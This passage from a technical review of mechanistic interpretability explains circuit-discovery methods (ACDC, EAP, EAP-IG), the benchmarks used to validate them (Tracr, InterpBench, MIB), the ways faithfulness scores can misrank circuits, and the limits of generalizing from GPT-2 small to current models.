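In step 4, the method uses cautious estimates of these probabilities, so its guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence. Every firm decision to include or exclude an edge stays the same after up to *r* changes to the prompts, where a change adds, removes or replaces one prompt:

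r = ⌊ln(1.5 − τ) / ln p⌋

The brackets mean rounding down. With *p* = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, the ratio is 1.17, so the guarantee covers one change. Raising *p* to 0.9 extends the guarantee to five changes but leaves each search only about a tenth of the prompts.

Anani and colleagues applied the method to EAP-IG circuits in GPT-2 small. Each circuit below reached 100% accuracy on prompts like those used to find it:

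| Task | Edges kept by EAP-IG | Edges kept after certification |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | 30% | 12.9% |
| IOI-Hard | 20% | 12.5% |
| Greater-Than | 4% | 1% |

On a different set of IOI-Hard prompts, the certified circuit was right 91% of the time and the ordinary one 85%. The researchers chose *p* and τ separately for each task and reported the best result, so the benefit might be smaller on a new task with preset values. Because the program reuses earlier calculations, running the extra searches took only about 2.4 times as long in total as a single search.

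The guarantee covers only changes to the prompts, with the search algorithm and every other setting fixed. It doesn't show that a circuit is faithful, since a search that always returned the same wrong edges would also pass. It also doesn't usually cover bootstrap resampling, because a bootstrap sample of 1,000 prompts leaves out about 370 of the originals, and the largest guarantee that Anani and colleagues report covers 59 changes.

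### What to state and what range to report

A reader can compare a circuit's score with an earlier one only if the paper states:

- all six ablation choices;
- the exact measure, and whether the researchers averaged before or after calculating percentages;
- the clean and corrupted prompts, the number used for scoring, and the number behind each average;
- the search algorithm, its objective and its cut-off;
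- the circuit's size, both as a number of edges and as a share of all edges under the same counting rule;
- how many specifications the researchers tried, and how many failed or produced no circuit.

One of the scores should use exactly the same settings as the earlier study. Another should match what the paper claims about the circuit. Miller and colleagues recommend testing edges if the circuit specifies edges, and particular token positions if it specifies those. Where several settings are reasonable, the paper should give the lowest and highest scores as well as the score from the researchers' preferred settings. For the replacement value, a sensible minimum is to try both averages and values from another prompt.

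The paper should also report:

- the median score across prompts, the interquartile range, and the worst cases;
- scores for the full model, for the model with everything ablated, and for random circuits of the same size;
- the average overlap across at least 100 bootstrap samples, with circuit size held fixed;
- the share of specifications that support the main conclusion.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest an average overlap of 80% as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Mahale considers minimums of 80%, 90% and 95% for the share of specifications that agree. In the IOI study, 41% of specifications agreed on the most common statement.

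The new IOI circuit from the start of this section might score 95% under Wang and colleagues' settings, but between 70% and 115% under other reasonable ones. If the original circuit scored between 65% and 120% under the same alternatives, the overlapping ranges would not show which circuit is better. The researchers would need to compare the two circuits setting by setting, on the same prompts. Even a consistently higher score would not prove that a circuit is better, because faithfulness scores can favour a worse circuit.

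## Using published circuits and benchmarks as answer keys for new methods

A researcher with a new circuit-finding algorithm has to show that it finds the right circuits. One way is to run it on a task that someone has already analysed by hand, such as indirect object identification (IOI), and treat the published circuit as an answer key. Researchers can also use models built around a known mechanism, or score a circuit's behaviour without a list of correct parts. These tests can rank the same methods differently.

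### How ACDC removes edges

Conmy and colleagues divide circuit research into three steps: choose a behaviour, prompts and a measure; choose the units to study; then patch again and again until only the necessary connections are left. Their algorithm, ACDC, automates the third step. It starts with the full model G and gradually reduces it to a smaller circuit H:

1. List the components in order from the output back to the input.
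2. Take the first component and go through the edges that lead into it.
3. Replace one edge's value with its value on the corrupted prompt, leaving all earlier removals in place.
4. If this barely changes the output, remove the edge for good. Otherwise, restore it.
5. Repeat for the component's other edges, then move to the next component.

"Barely" means that the removal passes this test:

D(G ‖ H without the edge) − D(G ‖ H) < τ

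Here D is the KL divergence, which measures how far one set of output probabilities is from another and is 0 when they match. The researcher chooses the threshold τ. If τ is 0.01 and the divergence is currently 0.100, the method removes an edge if doing so raises the divergence to 0.105, but keeps it if the divergence would rise to 0.120. The threshold limits how much each removal can raise the divergence, but not the total increase. For example, 500 removals that each raise the divergence by 0.002 would raise it by 1.0 in total.

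ACDC is a greedy algorithm, so it never restores what it has removed. Suppose heads A and B can each perform the same function. If ACDC tests A first, removing it has little effect, but B then becomes essential and stays. If it tests B first, A stays instead. Conmy and colleagues found one case in which the order changed their results.

The search is also slow. Seth and colleagues point out that it needs one forward pass per candidate edge. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges at the level of detail Conmy and colleagues used.

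### Edge attribution patching

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) introduces a faster method, edge attribution patching (EAP). It estimates every edge's effect from gradients, sorts the edges by the absolute size of the estimate, and keeps the top *k*. For an edge from component *u* to component *v*, Seth and colleagues write the score as

score(u → v) = (x_u − x′_u) · ∂M/∂x_v

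The vectors x_u and x′_u are the outputs of *u* on the clean and corrupted prompts, x_v is the input to *v*, and M is the measure, such as the logit difference. The gradient ∂M/∂x_v, taken on the clean run, is how much M changes per small change in that input. If x_u is (2, 1), x′_u is (0, 1) and the gradient is (0.3, 0.5), the score is 2 × 0.3, or 0.6, so patching this edge should lower the logit difference by about 0.6.

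EAP doesn't work with ACDC's measure, the KL divergence from the full model. This divergence is at its minimum, 0, when nothing has changed, so its gradient there is 0 and so is every EAP score.

The gradient can also mislead when M does not change linearly with an input. Suppose M rises one-for-one with an input *z* until *z* reaches 1 and then stays flat. If *z* is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, patching lowers M by 1. But the gradient at 3 is 0, so EAP scores the edge 0.

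EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) reduces this problem by averaging the gradient over *n* points between the corrupted and clean values:

score(u → v) = (x_u − x′_u) · (1/n) Σ ∂M/∂x_v, taken at x′_v + (k/n)(x_v − x′_v) for k = 1 to n

In the example, five steps put *z* at 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. Only the first has a gradient of 1, so the average is 0.2 and the score is 3 × 0.2, or 0.6. This is still below the true effect of 1, but much closer to it than 0. With one step, the formula is the same as EAP.

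*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) compared different numbers of steps. Two steps were too few for Greater-Than, but any number above two gave similarly high faithfulness on all three tasks tested. The study used five steps, which takes about five times as long as EAP.

EAP-IG has two common versions. EAP-IG-inputs moves the token embeddings from corrupted to clean and computes the rest of the model's activations from them. EAP-IG-activations moves the internal activations directly, one layer at a time, so it needs more passes.

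### Exact patching as a key

If a method claims only to estimate patching effects, the obvious key is exact activation patching. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, used it to study where the estimates go wrong. They trace most of the error to the way later layers respond to a patch, and correct for it with second derivatives. For an activation *a* that changes by δ:

true effect = M(a + δ) − M(a)

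estimate = gradient · δ

correction = ½ δᵀHδ

*H* is the matrix of second derivatives. If M is a² and *a* goes from 1 to 2, the true effect is 3, the estimate is 2, and the correction adds the missing 1. In a real network, some error usually remains after the correction. Zhang and Wang treat an estimate as suspect if the ratio of the correction's size to the estimate's size is above 0.3.

On IOI in GPT-2, the uncorrected estimates recovered 19 of the 20 heads in the exact-patching key, and the corrected ones recovered all 20. Head 4.11 ranked 7th by exact patching but 27th by the uncorrected estimate, which was 4.4 times too small. The correction moved it up to 12th. (Zhang and Wang call it a duplicate-token head, but Wang and colleagues list it as a previous-token head.) A single correction can overshoot. On IOI in Pythia-410M, it raised the error on the five most important components from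 22% to 47%, while a version that splits the change into five smaller steps lowered the error to 18%.

Accurate estimates of patching effects don't guarantee a good circuit, because exact patching measures one edge at a time, and removing many edges together can have a quite different effect. They also aren't always necessary, since *Have Faith in Faithfulness* reports that EAP-IG finds faithful circuits even though its scores are not close to the exact patching effects.

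### Scoring a search against a hand-found circuit

To compare a search with a published circuit, Conmy and colleagues treated every edge as a yes-or-no question and calculated two rates:

true-positive rate = edges in both circuits / edges in the published circuit

false-positive rate = extra edges the search returned / edges outside the published circuit

A looser threshold usually raises both the true positive rate and the false positive rate. Plotting one against the other over a range of thresholds gives a ROC curve, and the area under it (AUROC) summarises the curve as a single number. An area of 1 is perfect, and a random ranking gives about 0.5.

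Conmy and colleagues compared ACDC on five known circuits with two older methods: subnetwork probing, which learns by gradient descent which parts to keep, and a method that ranks components by an importance score. ACDC had the largest area under the ROC curve on IOI, Greater-Than and one artificial task, but it failed in some settings. The results depended heavily on the choice of corrupted prompts and metric. For example, ACDC did well on Docstring with the task's own metric, but did worse on IOI with the logit difference.

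The best-known ACDC result is for the Greater-Than circuit. ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which earlier manual work had found. These edges covered all five types of component in the circuit, but that is a much easier test than recovering every edge. Geng and colleagues use a version of the circuit with 235 edges, of which ACDC found at most 29%.

The false-positive rate can also be misleading, because most edges are outside the circuit. Suppose a search finds 80% of the 963-edge IOI circuit, or 770 edges, in a model with 32,000 edges. With a false-positive rate of 5%, it also returns about 1,550 wrong edges, which make up two-thirds of the result. Reporting precision, the share of returned edges that are in the key, makes this visible.

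### Why a hand-found circuit is an imperfect key

A published circuit may leave out parts that matter. The IOI circuit includes only attention heads, although Wang and colleagues' ablations showed that the task also depends on the first MLP. If a search returns that MLP, scoring it against the published circuit will count a correct discovery as a mistake.

The key may also include parts that do very little. Backup head 9.0 only just qualified for the IOI circuit, and a search that drops it loses a true positive. For Docstring, Geng and colleagues found circuits of the same size that did slightly better than the published one, which matched the full model's answers 34% of the time. Circuits from ACDC averaged 36%, and those from a mask-learning method averaged 37%. A search shouldn't be penalized for differing from a key with these flaws.

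Every hand-found circuit depends on the ablation used to find it. Wang and colleagues replaced activations with averages, while ACDC normally replaces them with values from corrupted prompts, so one circuit may include an edge that the other leaves out without either being wrong. Seth and colleagues note that changing the ablation can even reverse the ranking of search methods.

A low score against a hand-found circuit is therefore a reason to examine the edges where the two circuits differ. Ablating those edges with both the original replacement values and the new ones will show whether the search made a mistake, the published circuit is incomplete, or the two studies addressed different questions.

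### Models with a built-in mechanism

Another solution is to build a model whose structure is known in advance. *Tracr* (2023) presents a compiler that turns a short, readable program into the weights of a transformer, so researchers can test whether a method recovers the program's structure. The paper compares ordinary interpretability research to inventing a microscope lens without pointing it at a familiar shape. It also acknowledges that compiled models will probably never include full language models.

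Even when researchers know the program a model implements, they still have to choose which ablation to use. Conmy and colleagues tried ACDC on two Tracr models, one that reverses a list and one that calculates the proportion of "x" characters so far. ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly at any threshold above 0 when it replaced activations with zeros, but it did poorly on both when it used values from corrupted prompts. At least for the second model, the reason is the edge that Miller and colleagues found to carry only token positions. The circuit needs that edge under zero ablation but not with corrupted values.

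Compiled weights also look very different from trained ones. *InterpBench* (2024) narrows this gap with 85 transformers trained to follow circuits from Tracr. The training method rewards a model when swapping a component's value between two inputs has the same effect as the matching swap in the compiled program, and penalises it when components outside the circuit affect the output. InterpBench also includes a model with six layers of four heads, trained to implement a simplified version of the IOI circuit.

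These models are still small and their tasks are simple. InterpBench also defines its circuits by components, while most search methods return edges, so its answer keys have to be translated into edges. Geng and colleagues kept every outgoing edge of each listed component to reproduce the original computation, which added hundreds of edges in one model. Many of the extra edges may do nothing, so the answer key can include unnecessary edges even when the mechanism is known. They left out the IOI model because they could not get its conversion to work.

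### Circuit scores in MIB

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which mostly does not use a fixed answer key. It has two tracks. The circuit track compares methods for finding the components and edges a model uses for a task, and the causal-variable track compares methods for finding where a model stores a particular quantity.

The benchmark's main models are GPT-2 small, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Its circuit tasks are IOI, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and ARC school science questions. The benchmark specifies the corrupted version of each prompt, and it keeps one test set private to discourage tuning methods to the test. For IOI, the private set has names and objects that do not appear in the public data.

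Mueller and colleagues score each circuit C by

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where *m* is the logit difference, N is the full model and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. A score of 0 means the circuit does no better than the fully ablated model, and 1 means it matches the full model. They calculate *f* at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to 100%, and combine the results in two ways:

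- **CPR** is the area under the curve of *f* against circuit size. Higher is better, so it favours parts that help the model do the task.
- **CMD** is the area between that curve and 1. Lower is better, so it favours circuits that match the full model, including the parts that work against the right answer.

Suppose *f* is 0 for an empty circuit, 1.4 with half the edges and 1 with all of them. By the trapezoidal rule, CPR is 0.35 + 0.60, or 0.95. CMD applies the same rule to the distances from 1, which are 1, 0.4 and 0, so it is 0.35 + 0.10, or 0.45. A circuit that outperforms the model at the halfway point therefore gets a better CPR but a worse CMD than one that matches it there.

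These results cover the methods Mueller and colleagues tested. The InterpBench column shows how well each method recovers a known IOI circuit (higher is better). The other columns show CMD (lower is better).

| Method | InterpBench AUROC | GPT-2, IOI | Qwen, IOI | Llama, ARC Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run |
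| EAP with averages | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| EAP with corrupted values | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.37 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.69 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG-inputs is best on average. Its lead in CMD is small. It averages 0.068 over the 11 columns for the four main models, compared with 0.075 for ordinary EAP with corrupted values. Its lead in CPR is much larger.

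Exact patching was among the best methods for IOI in GPT-2, but it was far behind EAP-IG in Qwen, and it did worse than chance at recovering the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this is because the method is slow, so they had to use fewer prompts, and because the effect of changing a single edge may not predict what happens when many edges change together.

The known circuit and CMD also give conflicting results for EAP. Using averages instead of corrupted values improved recovery of the known circuit from 0.73 to 0.78, but made CMD for GPT-2 almost ten times worse. MIB's behavioural tests replace values with those from corrupted prompts, which favours searches that do the same. The tests also put node methods at a disadvantage, because keeping one component counts as keeping all its outgoing edges.

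**Large circuits dominate both scores.** With the ten sizes that Mueller and colleagues chose, circuits containing at least 20% of the edges account for about 85% of the weight, and those with 5% or less for about 7%. The published IOI circuit has about 3% of GPT-2's edges. A method could fail completely at 2% and below, match the model perfectly at every larger size, and still have a CMD of about 0.03. Anyone who wants a circuit small enough to study by hand therefore needs *f* at that size as well as the total.

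A high CPR also doesn't mean that a circuit behaves like the full model. EAP-IG-inputs scored 3.20 on IOI in Gemma, so its circuits averaged more than three times the full model's effect. Its CMD for the same task was 0.04, but a CPR of 3.20 implies a CMD of at least 2.20, so the two scores must describe different sets of circuits. One set was probably chosen for helpful edges and the other for strong edges of either sign.

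### Causal variables in MIB

In the second track, researchers start with a proposed algorithm and try to find where the model stores one of the algorithm's variables, such as whether to carry a one in addition. They submit a location in the model, a function that rewrites the model's internal vector there as a set of features, and a list of the features that are supposed to hold the variable.

The test swaps those features between two prompts. In 17 + 25, the units add up to 12, so the algorithm carries a one and gives 42. In 30 + 47, there is nothing to carry. If the features hold the carry and nothing else, moving them from the second prompt to the first should make the model answer 32. The score is the percentage of swaps that produce the predicted answer.

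Distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses the proposed algorithm to learn directions in the vector, generally did best. One test was to find the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. DAS scored 91% in Llama's best layer, compared with 73% for a selection of the vector's own entries and 65% for sparse autoencoder features. Across the benchmark, sparse autoencoder features were no better than the vector's own entries. No method did well on the carry. The best score in Llama was 65%, and results in Gemma were no better than chance.

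Researchers can use published circuits to choose which model components to examine. For the indirect object identification (IOI) task, Mueller and colleagues examined only the four S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small, which carry both the repeated name and its position. When they assigned each whole head to either the name or the position, the best split put position in heads 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6 and the name in head 8.10. Directions learned within the heads separated name from position even better.

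### The 2025 shared task

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition built on MIB. Three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track, and one team entered two methods in the causal-variable track.

One circuit team averaged the scores from several search methods. A second repeated the search on resampled prompts and dropped edges whose effect changed sign. It also controlled the mix of helpful and harmful edges and chose the final circuit by optimisation instead of taking edges in order of score. The third team scored complete paths from input to output.

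| Method | CPR: GPT-2, IOI | CPR: Qwen, IOI | CMD: GPT-2, IOI | CMD: Qwen, IOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-inputs (baseline) | 1.85 | 1.63 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Average of four methods | 2.43 | 1.88 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Stable edges with optimisation | 1.89 | 1.71 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Complete paths | 2.24 | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.57 |

Arad and colleagues found that the best method depended on the measure. Averaging gave the highest CPR for IOI, while filtering out unstable edges did especially well on CMD. They write that every entry was better than or comparable to the strongest baselines, but their tables contain clear exceptions. The path method's CMD of 0.57 on Qwen is close to the 0.72 for random edges. Filtering scored 0.45 on multiple-choice questions in Llama, where ordinary EAP scored 0.09.

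Many entries covered only some of the models and tasks, and the competition did not compare running times. These scores date from November 2025 and the leaderboard is still open, so a new method needs to be compared with the current entries.

In the causal-variable track, both entries added non-linear steps to DAS. When tested on Llama with questions about cities, one entry raised the average score for identifying the country from 58% to 70%. It did not improve the score for the carry variable, which was 53% compared with 54% for ordinary DAS. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible non-linear function may compute the variable itself instead of finding it in the model. One way to check is to run the same method on a model with random weights.

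### When the score favours the worse circuit

A benchmark without a fixed key relies on its faithfulness score to recognise a better circuit. Geng and colleagues tested this by comparing circuits of equal size. They scored each circuit twice, on separate sets of 100 prompts:

- Faithfulness, F, was the negative KL divergence between the circuit's output probabilities and the full model's.
- Held-out behaviour, Q, was the percentage of answers that matched the full model's. For Greater-Than, it was the percentage of valid end years.

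They called a pair misranked if the circuit with the lower Q had the higher F. To study the score apart from any search method, they first edited known circuits by replacing some parts with the same number of others. When both F and Q used values from other prompts, F misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs on the four language-model tasks. When F used zero ablation instead, the rate on Greater-Than rose to 53.4%.

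They then compared the circuits that four search methods found on the same four tasks. Edge-SP is a version of subnetwork probing that learns which edges to keep.

| Search method | Misranked pairs | Average loss in Q when misranked |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.82 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.10 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.87 points |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 1.96 points |

The average losses are small. Geng and colleagues tested each prompt with three sets of replacement values, so a circuit gives 300 answers on a task such as IOI, and a loss of 0.87 to 1.96 points is about three to six of them. If two circuits were equally good, F and Q would disagree about half the time by chance, so a search that returns many similar circuits will produce many misranked pairs. This may be why the rates are higher here than for the edited circuits, which varied more in quality.

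Larger failures do occur. Geng and colleagues also scored the discovered circuits by logit difference and probability difference, under all three kinds of ablation. In 8.5% of 15,948 comparisons, all three scores favoured the circuit with the lower Q, so switching to another score would not have helped. The loss was at least 5 points in 144 comparisons (0.9%).

Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to what they call context distortion. Ablating everything outside a circuit also changes the inputs to the parts inside it, and this harms some circuits more than others. To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs that stayed misranked on new prompts and had a gap in Q of at least 0.5 points. They restored some of the full model's values outside both circuits, trying up to 50 combinations per pair. For 96 pairs, at least one combination corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts.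 Restoring about 5% of the possible groups of connections was enough for 60 pairs.

This is good evidence that the surrounding values affect the ranking, but weaker evidence that the original ranking was wrong, because a search over 50 combinations might overturn many correct rankings too. Running the same search on correctly ranked pairs would show how often it flips correct rankings. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that restored values can also give a circuit information it could not compute by itself.

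### Can the held-out test settle which circuit is better?

Q is itself an ablation test that replaces everything outside the circuit with values from other prompts, so it distorts the context in the same way. If F uses zeros instead, a disagreement between F and Q shows that the two ablations favour different circuits, but not which is right.

When both use values from other prompts, they differ only in the prompts and the scoring rule. Suppose the full model always gives Mary 95% and John 5%. Circuit A gives Mary 51% and John 49% on every prompt. Circuit B matches the model exactly on 98 prompts out of 100 and picks John on the other two. Q is 100% for A and 98% for B, so a higher F for B would count as a misranking, even though B is much closer to what the model does.

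Another limit is that Q doesn't reliably rank the known mechanism first. On all ten InterpBench models that Geng and colleagues tested, circuits from EAP-IG had an average Q at least as high as the built-in circuit's. On one model, the averages were 99.79% for EAP-IG and 97.33% for the built-in circuit. This may be because the converted answer keys contain idle edges, so another circuit of the same size can include more useful ones.

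Geng and colleagues accept that a circuit can match the model's answers without using the same mechanism. Q can therefore show that a circuit fails to reproduce the behaviour, but it can't distinguish between two circuits that both succeed. A better way to distinguish them is to run an intervention on the full model for which they predict different results. For example, if only one circuit sends information from head A to head B, path patching can test that route with the rest of the model intact.

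### Which key for which claim

| Claim about a new method | Suitable key | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|
| It estimates patching effects accurately | exact patching with the same prompts and measure | accurate effects for single edges may not add up to a good circuit |
| It finds what manual analysis found | a hand-found circuit | use the original ablation and units, and investigate the disputed edges |
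| It recovers the true mechanism | Tracr and InterpBench models | success on small, artificial models may not carry over |
| Its circuits behave like the full model | CMD in MIB | report results at small sizes separately |
| It finds parts that help with a task | CPR in MIB | a high score can mean that the circuit exaggerates the behaviour |
| It finds where a model stores a variable | the causal-variable track in MIB | check that the method does not compute the variable itself |
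| One circuit is a better explanation than another of equal size | an intervention for which they predict different results | make the predictions before running it |

To show that a method is better in general, researchers need to test it against at least one answer key with a known mechanism and also on ordinary language models. EAP with averages, for example, would look strong if tested only on InterpBench but weak if tested only on GPT-2.

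## Judging how far findings from a few small models carry

Hand-found circuits that can serve as answer keys exist for only a few models. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* lists six circuits head by head, three in GPT-2 small and one each in GPT-2 medium, Pythia-160M and Llama 7B.

Nobody seems to have published a count of circuit studies by model and task. Surveys usually sort papers by method instead. The table of papers in *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), for example, lists the internal object each paper studied and the methods it used, but not the model.

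The nearest count of which models researchers study comes from *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026), which reviewed 337 papers on how transformers handle syntax. BERT, an early Google model that fills in missing words, accounts for 30% of the results, or 62% together with GPT-2 and two BERT variants. Only 140 of the papers look at internal mechanisms, so these percentages are weak evidence about circuit research in particular.

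CircuitKIT gives more direct evidence. Seth and colleagues report that they had tested six of its thirteen discovery algorithms on GPT-2, Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, but had validated the other seven only on GPT-2 and IOI. This describes only tests of CircuitKIT's own code. Li and Subramani, for instance, ran RelP, one of the seven, on five larger models.

New methods are often tested first on the same models and tasks. *IBCircuit* (2026) learns which components to keep and was tested mainly on GPT-2 with the IOI and Greater-Than tasks. Anani and colleagues used the same two tasks and a harder version of IOI, all in GPT-2 small.

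### Why researchers keep choosing the same models

The most obvious reason to study small models is that they need less compute. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that training cross-layer transcoders for a model with 9 billion parameters can take thousands of GPU-hours. GPT-2 small has 124 million parameters and runs on a laptop.

Existing tools also influence which models researchers study. *Pando* (2026) fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B to follow known decision rules, then tested whether interpretability methods could help recover the rules. It used this model because experiments on it are quick and it already had the Gemma Scope dictionaries and support in circuit-tracer. Free dictionaries may therefore shift much of the research from GPT-2 small to Gemma 2 2B without increasing the variety of models studied.

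Researchers also choose familiar tasks so that they can compare their results with earlier ones. *IBCircuit* gives this reason for using IOI and Greater-Than, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* gives it for using IOI. Each new study of a familiar task adds results to compare against, which gives the next researcher another reason to use it.

A newer drawback of familiar tasks is that language models have been trained on text about them. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* reproduces an answer in which Anthropic's Claude describes the IOI circuit from memory. Claude names the paper and the main types of head, but wrongly states that the model should predict the repeated name. An AI agent that appears to discover this circuit may only be repeating its training data, so a test of such agents needs an unpublished circuit.

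### What may not carry over

Trott compares generalizing from a few models to sampling in other sciences. Researchers usually study one model but want to draw conclusions about many, and a difference in architecture, starting weights or training data might change the circuit. Trott points out that nobody has worked out what a representative sample of language models would be.

Some authors assume that results transfer. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) compares GPT-2 small to a laboratory mouse and claims that well-tested experiments on it transfer easily to most language models because its architecture is typical. In the same passage, the paper predicts that the results would be less clear in far more powerful models, which is a reason to doubt easy transfer.

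In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, Sawant and Krejčí (2026) describe the universality hypothesis, the more general idea that similar networks trained on similar data form similar circuits. They write that efforts to understand language models would be practically doomed if the hypothesis were false. That would explain why researchers hope it is true, but it isn't evidence for it. Even if it were false, researchers could still analyse important models one at a time.

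Even models with the same architecture can differ in mechanism. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-2 small with five other models of the same design that shared a training recipe and differed from one another only in random seed. All six were at least 98.9% accurate on IOI.

For each model, He and colleagues looked for the smallest set of heads that carries the answer. They replaced the outputs of a set of heads with those heads' outputs on a different prompt and counted how often the model then gave that prompt's answer. A set passed if this rate was above a threshold. GPT-2 small needed three heads, since no pair among its 144 heads passed. Each of the other models needed two, and only one pair passed in each.

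This is consistent with the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues found. Half of those heads help determine which name is right, and most of the rest are backups or reduce the score of the right answer, while this test requires only enough heads to account for the result. The number also depends on the threshold. At 0.95, the five sister models needed either two or three heads, and one of them went from two to three and back during the second half of its training. A claim about the exact number of heads is therefore unlikely to hold even for close relatives of GPT-2 small.

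Size and ability could matter more. Mueller and colleagues warn that GPT-2 small, which is less capable and was trained on less data than the other models in their benchmark, may rely on qualitatively different mechanisms. The same search method can also perform differently across models, as exact patching did on IOI in GPT-2 and Qwen.

### How current models differ from GPT-2 small

| Feature | GPT-2 small | Common in current open models |
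|---|---|---|
| Position | a learned vector added to each token's starting vector | rotation of queries and keys inside each attention layer |
| Keys and values | separate for every head | shared by a group of heads |
| MLP neurons | one input direction each | two input directions, multiplied together |
| Choice of MLP | every token uses the same one | in many large models, a router picks a few "experts" for each token |
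| Training after pretraining | none | instruction tuning and reinforcement learning |
| Answer | usually studied as the next token | often comes after a long stretch of written reasoning |

**Position encoding.** In GPT-2, position is part of the residual stream from the start, so any component can read it. A researcher can also pass the position vectors through a head's query and key matrices to see whether it prefers the previous token, without running any text. Rotary encoding, which Llama and many other models use, has no such vectors. It rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position, so their match depends on the distance between them:

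score(m, n) = q_mᵀ R(n − m) k_n

Here *q_m* is the query at position *m*, *k_n* is the key at position *n*, and *R* is the rotation for the distance between them. Suppose the query and the key are both (1, 0) and each token of distance adds 60° of rotation. The score is 1 at the same position, 0.5 one token back and −0.5 two tokens back. A calculation from the query and key matrices alone would leave out this effect of distance.

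A change in position encoding most affects one part of the IOI account, the S-inhibition heads' signal about which position to avoid. In GPT-2 small, this signal mattered more than the signal about which name to avoid. Tigges and colleagues found the same types of head in Pythia, which uses rotary encoding, so the heads' roles can survive the change. Their measurements don't show whether position still matters more than the name.

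Llama 3.1 8B uses grouped-query attention, in which each layer has 32 query heads but only eight sets of keys and values, so four heads share each set. Each head has its own query, so the four can still attend to different positions. A researcher can change the keys or values of a single head in GPT-2, but changing a shared set in Llama affects all four heads unless the software makes a separate copy for each. Llama circuit diagrams that give every head its own key and value inputs therefore show connections that the model doesn't have, and edge counts for the two models are not directly comparable.

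**Gated MLPs.** A GPT-2 neuron computes one number from its input and passes it through a function that removes nearly all negative values. This is why each neuron in the Greater-Than circuit has a fixed pattern of promoted and suppressed years. A gated MLP instead computes

output = W_down (act(W_gate z) ⊙ W_up z)

where *z* is the input, *act* is the activation function and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. If a neuron's gate is 2 and its other input is 3, the activation is 6. If the other input is −3, the activation is −6, and the neuron suppresses whatever it promoted before. A list of the tokens a neuron promotes would then be right for only some prompts.

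The multiplication also causes trouble for tools that split activations into parts. Contextual decomposition, one of the methods in CircuitKIT, separates each value into a relevant and an irrelevant part. Suppose the gate is 1 + 1 and the other input is 2 + 1, with the relevant part first. The product is 6, of which 2 comes from relevant parts alone and 1 from irrelevant parts alone. The remaining 3 mixes the two, and the tool needs a rule for dividing it. Seth and colleagues describe both their rule and their treatment of rotary encoding as approximations.

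**Mixture-of-experts layers.** Some models replace each MLP with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router selects a few for each token. The number of experts ranges from eight to more than 256. Barez and colleagues explain that patching one layer can change which experts later layers select. The measured effect then combines the direct effect of the patched value with the effect of the new experts. Gradient methods such as EAP also cannot predict a switch to another expert, because a gradient describes only small changes.

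One way to separate the effects is to run the patch twice, once letting the routing change and once keeping the later routing as it was before the patch. The difference between the two results is the effect of changed routing. The main language models in Mueller and colleagues' benchmark and in Li and Subramani's study have no mixture-of-experts layers, so their results don't show whether search methods work on models that do.

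GPT-2 small was not post-trained to follow instructions or refuse requests, so researchers can't use it to study how models do either. Post-training also changes the prompt format: chat prompts have special markers around each turn, and the model begins its answer after a marker rather than after a word such as "to" in the IOI sentence. A circuit defined "at the last token" may therefore refer to a different kind of position in a chat model.

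The logit difference measures a single choice between two tokens, but a model that reasons in writing may produce thousands of tokens before it answers. An early intervention can change all the text that follows. The clean and corrupted runs then contain different text, so there are no matching positions to patch between. A researcher can fix the text and study a single step, but the result would explain only that step, not why the model took this line of reasoning.

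Barez and colleagues note that architectures without ordinary attention, such as Mamba, raise further questions, including how to trace effects through a state that the model updates at each token. Researchers have adapted some tools to such models, including steering vectors, knowledge editing and tests of circuits, with varying success.

### Circuit studies on larger models

In 2023, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues at DeepMind published an early test of scale, *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* They studied how Chinchilla, a closed model with 70 billion parameters, picks the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question. Activation patching and the other standard tools worked at this size and identified a small set of attention heads and MLPs that produce the letter.

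Explaining what those heads do was harder. Some seemed to track an answer's place in the list, such as "second item". This explanation fit the heads' behaviour with the usual letters, but only partly fit it when the researchers replaced the letters with random ones. The study showed that finding important parts can scale to a large model, even when the explanation of what they do holds fully only for the original kind of prompt.

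*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) used attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, on tasks well beyond GPT-2 small's abilities, including planning rhymes and answering two-step factual questions. The paper reports that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried.

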